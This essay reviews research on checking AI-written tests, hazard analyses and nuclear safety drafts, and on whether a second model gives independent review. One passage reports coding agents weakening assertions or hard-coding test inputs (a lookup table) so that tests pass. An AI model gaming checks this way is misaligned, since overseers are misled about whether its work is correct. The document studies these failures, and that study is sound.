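CoverUp delivered only 91 suites because it could not get any tests to pass for the other 196 programs. The tools and their model, GPT-4o, are now old, so the exact numbers are of historical interest, but the rule is still in use.

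Although Copilot wrote its test suites with the faulty program in view, about 68% of them revealed the fault, compared with 14% in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. Mathews and Nagappan did not select the hardest fault for each task, which may explain much of the difference. A detection rate for AI-written tests means little unless readers know how the researchers chose the faults.

Mathews and Nagappan also ran the two filtering tools on a real fault in SymPy, a mathematics library that for more than three years contained the wrong Morse code for the digit 1. Both tools discarded the tests that involved encoding a 1, so the suites they delivered did not cover that digit.

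### Changing the code to fit the tests

In self-debugging, a model writes a program and some tests, runs the tests, and revises the program when one fails. This helps if the test is right, but a wrong test may lead the model to break a correct program.

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o wrote a correct function but also wrote a test that expected 1 where the specification called for 4. When the test failed, GPT-4o rewrote the function and made it wrong. Across the models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, pass rates mostly fell when the models debugged against their own tests and rose when they had correct ones. However, GPT-4o did gain from its own tests on harder problems.

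A variant worked consistently better. The model ran its program on the test inputs and examined what happened at each stage, without comparing the final output with its own expected result. In the GPT-4o example, the model then left the correct function unchanged. The inputs a model picks can evidently be useful even when its expected results are not, which fits the finding that AI-written tests often trigger faults without detecting them.

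A coding agent told to make tests pass can also weaken an assertion, or write code that recognises the test inputs, as the SpecBench agent did with its lookup table. One case doesn't show how often agents do this. But an assessor will see much the same record whether an agent edits a failing assertion until it passes or a tool does so because its designers told it to.

### Where AI-written assertions do better

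This problem is worse in older test generators. EvoSuite, a widely used generator for Java, runs the program and writes assertions that match its behavior. This treats the current code as correct, so EvoSuite can find almost no existing faults other than crashes. A language model can at least use names, comments and general knowledge to infer what the code should do.

Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, tested this on 36 real faults from open-source Java projects. For each fault, they removed the assertions from a developer's test that exposed it and asked a model to write new ones, without telling it that the code contained a fault. When they gave the model the whole faulty class (the unit of code that contains the function), its assertions failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one about 54% of the time. Every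 fault in the sample needed an assertion to expose it, so EvoSuite's approach would have found essentially none. The models were GPT-4o and StarCoder, both now old.

This is good evidence that AI-written assertions can catch faults in existing code. But the models had considerable help, because the developer's test already contained an input that triggered the fault, and finding such an input is often the hard part. The test's wording could also hint at the answer. In one test, the developer had named the relevant input "invalidAttribute".

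Models in this study succeeded more often when they saw more of the faulty code, but the extra code seems to have helped them write valid Java more than it helped them decide what the right answer was. The finding therefore may not contradict the results above. When the models saw only the developer's test, their success rate was 41%, and 49% of their assertions compiled, compared with 76% when they saw the whole faulty class. A rough calculation from the paper's averages suggests that, among the assertions that compiled, about 83% succeeded when the model saw only the test and about 70% when it saw the whole class.

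In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) also compare models with EvoSuite. They had four models replace the assertions in tests that EvoSuite had written for 24 Java projects, then planted small faults in the code and counted how many each version of the tests caught. The models' assertions caught more in 11 of 12 comparisons, by at most 2.4 percentage points, with all scores between about 17% and 21%. Both sets of assertions described correct code, because the faults were added afterwards. The results therefore show how well the tests catch later faults, but give little evidence about faults already present when the model wrote the test.

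In the same paper, the researchers measured more directly how faulty code sways a model's judgement. They showed GPT-5-mini a correct assertion and asked whether it was correct. The model answered yes 92% of the time when it also saw the correct code, and 65% of the time when the code contained a small planted fault. Warning a different model that the code might be buggy did not change the pattern. Replacing meaningful test and variable names with labels such as "test0" and "var1" lowered some models' accuracy by up to 15 points.

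In *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 178 publications up to July 2026. They conclude that feedback from compilers and test runs helps models produce tests that run, but that how much it helps with correct assertions and fault detection varies between studies. They list both as open problems.

### What a pass is worth at these rates

The detection rates of 14% and 25% can go straight into the odds formula, with the same starting point as before: 90% confidence, and a correct program that always passes. A faulty program passes 86% of the time if the model wrote the tests after the code, and 75% of the time if it wrote them from the description alone. The odds after a pass are

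$$\frac{9}{0.86} \approx 10.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{9}{0.75} = 12,$$

which correspond to confidence of about 91.3% and 92.3%. Writing the tests from the description is cheap and clearly better, but on faults like these it adds only one percentage point to what the assessor can believe.

These figures assume that the assessor's 10% doubt is entirely about hard faults. Suppose instead that half of it is about easy faults, which either set of tests would always catch. A pass then raises confidence to about 95.4% with tests written after the code, and to 96% with tests written from the description. The tests look much more useful, but almost entirely because they rule out the easy faults. All the remaining doubt is about the hard ones.

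A tool that keeps only passing tests does worse than either. Every suite it delivers passes, whether the program is correct or faulty, so a pass is no evidence that the program is correct, and confidence stays at 90%. The discarded tests might have been more informative. The tool's failures to produce a suite might be informative too. CoverUp could not produce one for 196 of the 287 faulty student programs, and if it fails less often on correct programs, a failure is evidence of a fault. Mathews and Nagappan ran the tools only on faulty programs, so that comparison still needs to be made. An assessor who receives a suite from such a tool has good reason to ask for the rejected tests as well.

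## Hazard analyses written by AI systems

A missing test usually shows up in the traceability table. Suppose the infusion pump's hazard analysis lists an overdose from two doses in quick succession, but nobody tests for it. The table then has a blank cell, and an auditor can ask why. If the analysis never lists that overdose, nobody writes a constraint or a test for it, and the table looks complete because it has no row for that hazard.

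Adding tests based on the same list of hazards won't reveal a missing hazard, because each test checks for a danger someone has already thought of. Trials and accident reports can reveal one, but a trial is unlikely to encounter a danger that arises once in a million uses, and an accident report comes only after people have been hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby trace many failures of complex systems to a boundary drawn too narrowly, around the machine and its operators. When an AI system drafts the analysis, that boundary comes largely from the description someone gave it.

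### What the software can complete

Tetteh and colleagues built an STPA tool that uses a language model to draft a hazard analysis. An engineer writes a short file with the system's name, a plain-prose description and a list of candidate commands. The engineer can also add a "starter pack" of common losses, hazards and controllers for cars, medical devices, aircraft or industrial plant. The tool then takes the language model through five steps.

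| Step | What the model works from | What determines the number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | The description | The model |
| Hazards | The description and the losses | The model |
| Control structure | The description | The model |
| Unsafe control actions | One slot for each command and each of the four types | The software |
| Safety constraints | One slot for each unsafe control action | The software |

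In the fourth step, the model must fill every slot with an unsafe control action or a written reason why that type does not apply. Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* warns that a single request to a chatbot to list hazards often produces output with an inconsistent structure. The slots address this weakness by requiring the model to cover each type, including commands that come too late.

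The slots only multiply what the model has already listed. If it lists $a_c$ commands for controller $c$, the software creates

$$N = 4\sum_c a_c$$

slots. Suppose the model lists three commands for the pump: give a dose the patient requests, give a dose the nurse requests, and sound the alarm. The software creates 12 slots and the model fills them all. If the model forgot the command that sets the continuous background flow, which is roughly the omission in Kansas State University's requirements, the four slots for that command never exist. No later step asks for them. An engineer who reviews each step in the tool's interactive mode can still add the command, but the tool also has a batch mode that runs from start to finish unattended.

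A filled slot can also be incomplete, because the software creates only one slot per type and a command may be unsafe in several contexts. For example, opening the train doors is dangerous both at speed and when the train has stopped away from a platform. A model could enter only one of these contexts and pass the completeness check, whereas Thomas's procedure would list both. The published procedure also ends with the constraints, omitting the last step of STPA, the search for causes of unsafe commands.

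Tetteh and colleagues had five models, all now old, analyze the hazards of an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for a drone. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 entries for unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Each command has four entries, and both analyses had the full set, so GPT-4o had listed about 11 commands per system and Claude Sonnet 4 about 46. The whole difference therefore came from the number of commands in the control structure, where the software enforces nothing. The longer analysis isn't necessarily better, since a model can split one command into several, and nobody compared either analysis with a list made by experts.

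The lists of losses agree better. Tetteh and colleagues print the lists that four of the models wrote for the pump, and all four include death or injury from wrong delivery of the drug. Only Claude Sonnet 4 listed infection through a contaminated fluid path, an ordinary danger for a device that feeds a drip. The other three models might still have identified it in a later step, but nothing required them to. The tool's output also shows whether every listed hazard has at least one unsafe control action, but this doesn't reveal hazards missing from the list.

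The analysis also depends on the description the model is given. In another experiment, Tetteh and colleagues cut a system's description to 66 words, leaving out a component that compares the answers of several models. Their keyword search of the resulting analysis found nothing about the risks of such comparisons.

Even a technical failure can remove a constraint. Eight of DeepSeek-V3's answers broke off early, and the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable", so it wrote no constraints for them. The tool marks such entries, so a careful reviewer can find them, but someone who reads only the constraints would not know that anything was missing.

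### Rating hazards in cars

Researchers have used language models to write hazard analyses since at least 2023. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites such work on STPA, product risk assessment and HAZOP, a method in which a team looks for deviations in a process, such as too much flow in a pipe. The studies from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now obsolete.

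A large test of recent models comes from the car industry. Under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the driver or others can avoid harm). A lookup table turns the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. Events with low ratings get the label QM ("quality management"), which means they need no special safety requirements.

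*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 such analyses by certified engineers on industrial projects and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Given a malfunction, a driving situation and three worked examples, each model had to describe the hazardous event, say who was at risk and rate the event.

Another model graded the descriptions against the engineers' versions, and its grades agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. On a scale from 0 to 1, most models scored above 0.9 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for the chain of events and its fit with the situation. Wu and colleagues say that the models generally perform well at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with the low scores for the chain of events.

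The ratings were poor as well. Wu and colleagues measured them with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false ones within each safety level, then averages the results so that rare levels count as much as common ones. The best score, from GPT-5.5, was 0.261 out of a possible 1. A few fixed rules, such as "if a pedestrian is involved, severity is at the maximum", scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The highest plain accuracy was 53%, but this may be partly due to the large share of QM cases in the data.

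Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous kind of error more common. Among events that the engineers had placed at levels A to C, the share that the models rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41%. For level C, the highest in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A QM rating removes the event from the safety requirements, so it affects later work much as a missing hazard would.

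The model also overrated some hazards. In one example, a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers judged that the driver could easily avoid a collision and chose level B, whereas the model chose D. That error would cost the manufacturer money but would probably not hurt anyone.

Wu and colleagues also found that models often left out details such as a bend or a slippery surface. Their printed example may be unfair to the model. The engineers' version includes a downhill road and the model's does not, but the printed description of the situation doesn't include a slope. If the model saw only that text, it could not have known about the slope, though the engineers presumably did. Any analyst working from a form, human or AI, has the same disadvantage.

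The benchmark covers a single malfunction, unintended drive force, and gives it to the model in advance. It therefore measures how well models describe and rate a hazard they are given, but provides little evidence about whether they would have found it themselves. Measuring omissions is harder because it requires a complete reference list of hazards. If a model adds a hazard that the experts did not list, someone has to decide whether the model is wrong or the experts missed it.

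None of these experiments had one AI system write both a program and its hazard analysis. The clock-hour pump is therefore still an argument about what can happen, and these experiments don't measure how often it does. A fairly simple experiment could measure that. Researchers could give a model ambiguous requirements for devices like the pump, keep the programs based on a misreading, and ask the same model for a hazard analysis, once in the same session and once in a new one. They could then count how often the analysis lists the harm that the misreading causes.

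### A tool that analyses itself

Tetteh and colleagues then analyzed their own tool. Its controllers are the language model, the automatic checks, the component that compares models, the gate that blocks exports, and the engineer. They published the result as a list of 29 rules. Twenty-one govern what the model writes, such as citing only real standards and making every constraint measurable. The other eight govern the software around the model, such as logging each call and recording the model's version.

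The researchers then ran the tool on a description of itself and searched the output for keywords that matched each rule.

| Pair of models | Content rules found (of 21) | Machinery rules found (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

Both pairs had the full list of rules in their prompt, so a model could have repeated the rules without deriving them from the tool's design. Tetteh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a capable model can recover the rules from the design, and that the weaker pair scored lower because of its limited ability.

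Even without the list in the prompt, a perfect score would not show that the list is complete. Let $L$ be the published list, $F$ the rules that a new run finds, and $H$ all the rules that the tool really needs. The experiment measures

$$\frac{|F\cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{while completeness is} \qquad \frac{|F\cap H|}{|H|}.$$

If the tool needs 16 machinery rules and the first analysis found eight of them, a second run that finds the same eight recovers 100% of the first list but only 50% of the rules the tool needs. The recovery result shows that the procedure is consistent. A procedure that overlooks a danger for a systematic reason will probably overlook it again, and the repeated omission will not lower its recovery score.

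When the weaker pair ran with no rules in the prompt, its output matched six of the eight machinery rules, compared with three when it had the full list. It could not have copied the six from the prompt, which supports the claim that a model can find such dangers by looking at the tool's design. The result also undermines the explanation that the weaker pair scored three because it lacked ability. Over three runs, the averages were 4.7 without the list and 3.0 with it, so part of the gap is noise. The output was also longer without the list, and a longer text has more chances to match a keyword.

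The researchers repeated the self-analysis on a different AI tool, a code reviewer, and the stronger pair again matched all eight machinery rules. The prompt again included the list. As a control, they searched analyses of ordinary hardware, where the weaker pair matched almost none of the eight. They describe the hardware score as a floor of zero, but their appendix shows that Claude Sonnet 4's analyses of the infusion pump matched 3.7 of the eight on average. Some of these matches may be genuine, since a pump also keeps logs and runs software with version numbers, but the difference between AI tools and hardware is less clear than the paper suggests.

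The self-analysis by Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots and marked none as not applicable. This might make a reviewer suspicious, because the type "stopped too soon or continued too long" normally applies only to commands that last for some time, and many of the tool's actions, such as sending an email, do not.

In a separate test, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to elicit unsafe behaviour, such as inventing a citation or skipping a type of unsafe control action, and scored each answer from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 without any rules and 1.85 with the 21 content rules, and the share of fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. A general set of principles about being helpful and honest made almost no difference. Neither did adding the eight machinery rules, which mostly concern things that a single answer cannot show.

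Even with only 20 requests, the effect is clearly larger than chance would produce, which shows that specific instructions make a model's drafts more disciplined. The researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, and no practising safety engineer graded the drafts independently. The test also did not count how many real hazards the model found, so a draft could score 2 for honest citations and measurable constraints while missing the most important hazard.

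Tetteh and colleagues report that one of their results failed to replicate. In an early run, the number of machinery rules found rose steadily as the prompt became stronger, and peaked only with the full list. When they repeated the experiment with fixed settings, the counts for five prompts, from weakest to strongest, were 6, 2, 3, 2 and 3. A company could easily make the same mistake, and never find out, if it ran an AI hazard analysis once, liked the result and filed it.

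That experience also supports their case for logs and pinned versions. A provider can change a hosted model without notice, and fixing the random seed does not guarantee the same output. The tool therefore records the model's version and settings, and stores a fingerprint of each prompt and response so a reviewer can tell whether a later copy differs. These records cannot show that a hazard is missing, but if someone later finds a missing one, the records help identify other analyses that the same version produced. The export gate keeps a draft with known errors from people who might mistake it for a finished analysis.

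### Drafts for nuclear regulators

Nuclear developers already use AI for safety documents. TerraPower is building a reactor in Wyoming, and its founder Bill Gates said in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs and to help with paperwork such as permits from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who drafts safety documents with AI says it gets them "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but that the expert has to examine the result and remains responsible for it.

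The laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed trial in which a Microsoft tool based on GPT-4o drafted one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a reactor test facility. The reactor was hypothetical, and the tool drew on existing design descriptions, hazard evaluations and failure analyses, so it was writing up hazards that others had already analysed.

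Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the chapter and found errors. It described an emergency core cooling system and a boric acid control system, neither of which was a safety feature of this reactor. It gave a power of 600 megawatts for a facility that can host at most 20 megawatts. In a section that the researchers examined separately, the tool gave the limit for leaks from the containment building as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the design document set it at 5,500. A reviewer with the source document can catch that kind of error by comparing the two numbers.

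Omissions were harder to attribute to a single cause. The tool could not read tables or images, so the draft omitted parameters that engineers had recorded there. The tool also cuts its source documents into pieces before searching them, usually with some overlap. With the overlap set to zero, the draft covered the reactor building well but did not reliably reach the cooling systems, and readers cannot tell from a fluent draft that a setting has cut it short.

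Newer models did better on the same section. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the right leak rate. GPT-5.2 received full marks for factual correctness but did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The omission may be minor in a section about the facility's major structures, but it shows that a text can be factually correct and still leave out something important.

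The analysts estimated that the draft would save about half the time needed to write the document by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues later call this saving "demonstrated", but nobody timed a manual version for comparison. The estimate is plausible for drafting, but it doesn't cover the time a reviewer would need to find what the draft left out.

In a later test, a tool from the company Everstar turned the preliminary safety analysis of a similar hypothetical reactor into 208 pages of an NRC licence application. The Department of Energy (2026) says that this took one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. An expert then checked the result for accuracy, consistency and missing information. The tool also flagged information that an NRC application requires but the source document lacked. This is useful, but the tool was checking the document against the application's format.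 If the original analysis had overlooked a hazard, the converted document would probably have overlooked it too.

The NRC then reviews any real application itself. It has made a rule that lets applicants reuse analyses from reactor projects of the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports fears that the rule will weaken independent review, along with the agency's reply that nothing in the rule allows it to skip that review. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* opposes any use of generative AI in licensing, largely because such systems make factual errors. The wrong leak rate supports that objection, but omissions are a better reason for caution, because the wrong rate came from an old model and errors of this kind are the easiest for a reviewer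 to catch.

So far, people check these drafts. In FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, an NRC official says experts are "always validating" the outputs of the AI that the agency itself uses. However, the Department of Energy plans an AI agent that will compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance before submission, and NRC slides list reviews of some licence applications among the agency's own uses for generative AI. An agent that compares a document with guidance can confirm that every required part is there. But if the draft for a new type of reactor misses a hazard, the guidance may not mention it either, and someone who knows the design would have to notice the omission. An NRC commissioner quoted by FedScoop told Congress that the people the agency has lost are its "very senior, most experienced folks".

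## Whether a second AI model is an independent checker

A developer who distrusts an AI system's checks of its own work can use a second system. The second system might review the code, or it might write its own program from the same requirement for comparison. Either way, its value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Software engineers studied this question in human programmers long before language models, and most of their mathematics applies to AI systems too.

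In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input only once in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists systems that already compared two programs to catch errors. The Airbus A310 controlled its wing flaps and slats with two programs and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Some engineers also wanted to make testing cheaper by running two programs on a huge number of inputs and assuming that the output was right whenever they agreed, so nobody would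 have to work out the right answers. A developer who accepts one model's code because another model agrees with it is making much the same assumption.

### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The program had to evaluate 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

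Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it give the wrong answer in borderline cases. At least two others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for only one of the two possible angles, zero and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry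 and numerical analysis. They also suggested that ordinary testing may remove the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones.

The task was small and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other projects. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done. The original paper rejected independence for this program but did not conclude that N-version programming never works.

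### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can write programs that fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on input $x$. Two versions chosen separately both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that the system will meet gives

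$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

An engineer who assumed independence would get only the term $(E[\theta])^2$. Because the variance is never negative, this assumption never overestimates the chance of a joint failure, and it is exactly right only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that versions fail half the time on the same 1% of inputs and never fail on the rest. Their average failure rate is 0.005. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.000025. The actual probability is $0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025$, which is a hundred times higher.

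A majority vote of three versions fails on an input with probability $3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3$. In every row of the table below, a single version fails on 0.5% of inputs, but the rows differ in how those failures are spread across inputs.

| Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Share of inputs that are hard | Two versions fail together | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All of them | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
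| 5% | 10% | 0.025% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 0.625% | 0.4% | 0.56% |

Voting works well when many inputs are slightly hard. It doesn't help when versions fail half the time on the hard inputs. When they fail more often than that, voting makes the system less reliable because the wrong answer usually wins, and adding versions makes it even less reliable.

The last row applies to a shared misreading. If an unclear dose limit leads 80% of models to write the clock-hour pump, then $\theta$ is 0.8 on every input where the clock-hour rule and the true rule give different answers. A vote among those models would approve the overdose about 90% of the time.

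Assuming independence can be far too optimistic even without such extreme inputs. Eckhardt and Lee give a hypothetical example in which versions fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate of a vote below one in a billion. Because inputs vary in difficulty, seventeen are needed.

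Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions written by different methods. If methods A and B have their own difficulty functions, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If method A fails half the time on 1% of inputs and method B fails half the time on a different 1%, the two never fail together, which is better than independence. Developers therefore have good reason to look for a checker that tends to fail on different inputs. A model with a different name or owner will not necessarily do so.

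### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using the original specification. They combined 23 models with five harnesses (the software that lets a model edit files and run commands) and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. The models ranged from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests.

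On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. The pattern held within each of the three programming languages, where at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected number between about 3 and 24.

Using a different agent system helped only slightly. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

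Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to two of the 15 conditions. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that those points don't fit in a circle of radius 6.

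According to the abstract, many of the common failures come from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This part seems hard but not ambiguous, because the program must determine whether the points fit, and there is only one right answer. Two other conditions, which involve angles, were ambiguous. The specification didn't state which of two equivalent ways of measuring an angle to use, and rounding made them give different results in borderline cases.

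The repeated figure of 419 suggests that most of the remaining failures come from one group of programs with the same fault. The paper's voting results allow an estimate of the group's size. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible sets of three programs. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, then 5,406 of those sets would contain at least two of them and would fail on all 419. Those failures alone would give an average of 130.96 per set, close to the 130.99 that Ron and colleagues report.

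Voting removed nearly every fault except the common one. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for sets of three that voted, and 68% of the sets never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Much of the fall in the average comes from one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173, while the average for votes of three would change little. Voting would then remove roughly a quarter of the failures instead of two thirds. Protection against one very poor program is still useful, particularly if nobody knows in advance which one it is.

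These programs had all passed the acceptance test, but that is only weak evidence that they lacked the circle fault. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

The experiment also has a weakness that the original did not. The specification and discussions of its typical faults have been public for decades, and the models may have seen some of this in training. That could have made the programs better, more alike, or both. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible confounder.

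### Twelve models on 224 problems

Results from one specification may not generalize. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among groups of three or five of the remaining programs.

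To measure how much voting helped, they compared the actual gain with the gain that independence would have allowed:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{reliability of the vote} - \text{average reliability of its members}}{\text{reliability if failures were independent} - \text{average reliability of its members}}.$$

Reliability here is the share of cases in which a program, or a vote, passes every test for its problem. An effectiveness of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as it would if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it didn't improve reliability at all.

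| How the versions differ | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model throughout | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language throughout | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of prompt throughout | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Changing the model made the largest difference. When three versions were combined, each of the twelve models gained more from other models' versions than from further versions of its own. Changing the prompt had almost no effect, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. This suggests that telling the same model to act as a sceptical safety engineer may not produce an independent opinion, though Nogueira and colleagues tested prompts only for writing code, not for reviewing it.

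Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have raised it to about 0.95. These absolute figures call for some caution because the paper also reports counts implying that only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test.

The results depended heavily on which models were paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, reached an effectiveness of 0.69 with five versions. One pair of weak models had a negative score, meaning that voting made it less reliable than the average of its members. No pair beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and combining it with GPT-4.1-mini gave 0.97. For a developer with a fixed budget, one strong model may therefore be a better author than several models that vote. The strong model may still need a checker, because a weaker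 model can point out an occasional fault without having a vote.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, a program had to work out how values on a grid were connected. Most of the 34 faulty programs had the same underlying fault, even though the group produced 16 different patterns of failed tests. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. In another problem, many programs repeated a calculation step by step when a direct formula existed, and all of them ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

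The comparison with independence is somewhat harsh because it treats every test as equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, any variation in difficulty will then look like correlation. Nogueira and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by analysing ordinary inputs separately from edge cases (inputs at the limits of what the problem allows), and failures overlapped more on the edge cases. The cause of the overlap hardly matters to an assessor, because programs that fail together on hard inputs are no safer than programs that fail together because their authors think alike.

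The models in this study are well behind the current leaders, and the study left out the largest ones available at the time. The problems also had clear specifications with one right answer. Nogueira and colleagues call this a best case for independence, which seems right. Programs written from an unclear dose limit would reflect the same gaps in knowledge and could also contain the same misreading of the limit.

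### From second programs to second reviewers

A reviewer, unlike a second programmer, looks for faults in an existing program, test suite or hazard analysis. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the same mathematics applies, with hard-to-find faults in place of hard inputs. Let $\theta_A(i)$ be the chance that reviewer A misses fault $i$. Using reviewer A twice adds the variance of $\theta_A$ across faults to the chance that both reviews miss a fault, while using reviewers A and B adds the covariance of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$.

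Suppose half of the faults are easy for a model to find and half are hard. If it misses 20% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones, one review misses 55% of all faults.

| Second review | Faults that both reviews miss |
|---|---|
| A fresh session of the same model | 42.5% |
| A reviewer whose misses are independent | 30.25% |
| A reviewer that finds the opposite half hard | 18% |

Each additional session of the same model catches fewer new faults. After ten sessions, about 17% of the faults would remain, nearly all from the hard half. An engineer who assumed the sessions were independent would expect 0.25%. The result for a model from another maker could fall anywhere in the table, or even slightly above the top row if that model is a weaker reviewer with the same blind spots.

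As with tests, a fresh session has the advantage of not having seen the author's reasoning, but a reviewer loses some of that advantage as soon as it starts reading the work. A model would keep more of the advantage if it were asked to write down what the code is required to do before opening it.

Littlewood and colleagues were more hopeful about diverse checks than about diverse programs, because engineers can choose checks, such as testing and static analysis, that look for different kinds of faults. Two language models reading the same file have much more in common than those two methods do. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a check can find many faults without improving reliability much, if those faults rarely cause failures. For example, a reviewer could return thirty comments on a pump's code and still miss a problem with the dose limit.

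Research on models as judges gives some idea of where a second model falls in the table. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have matched about 33% of the time. Models from the same maker or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different makers.

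In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

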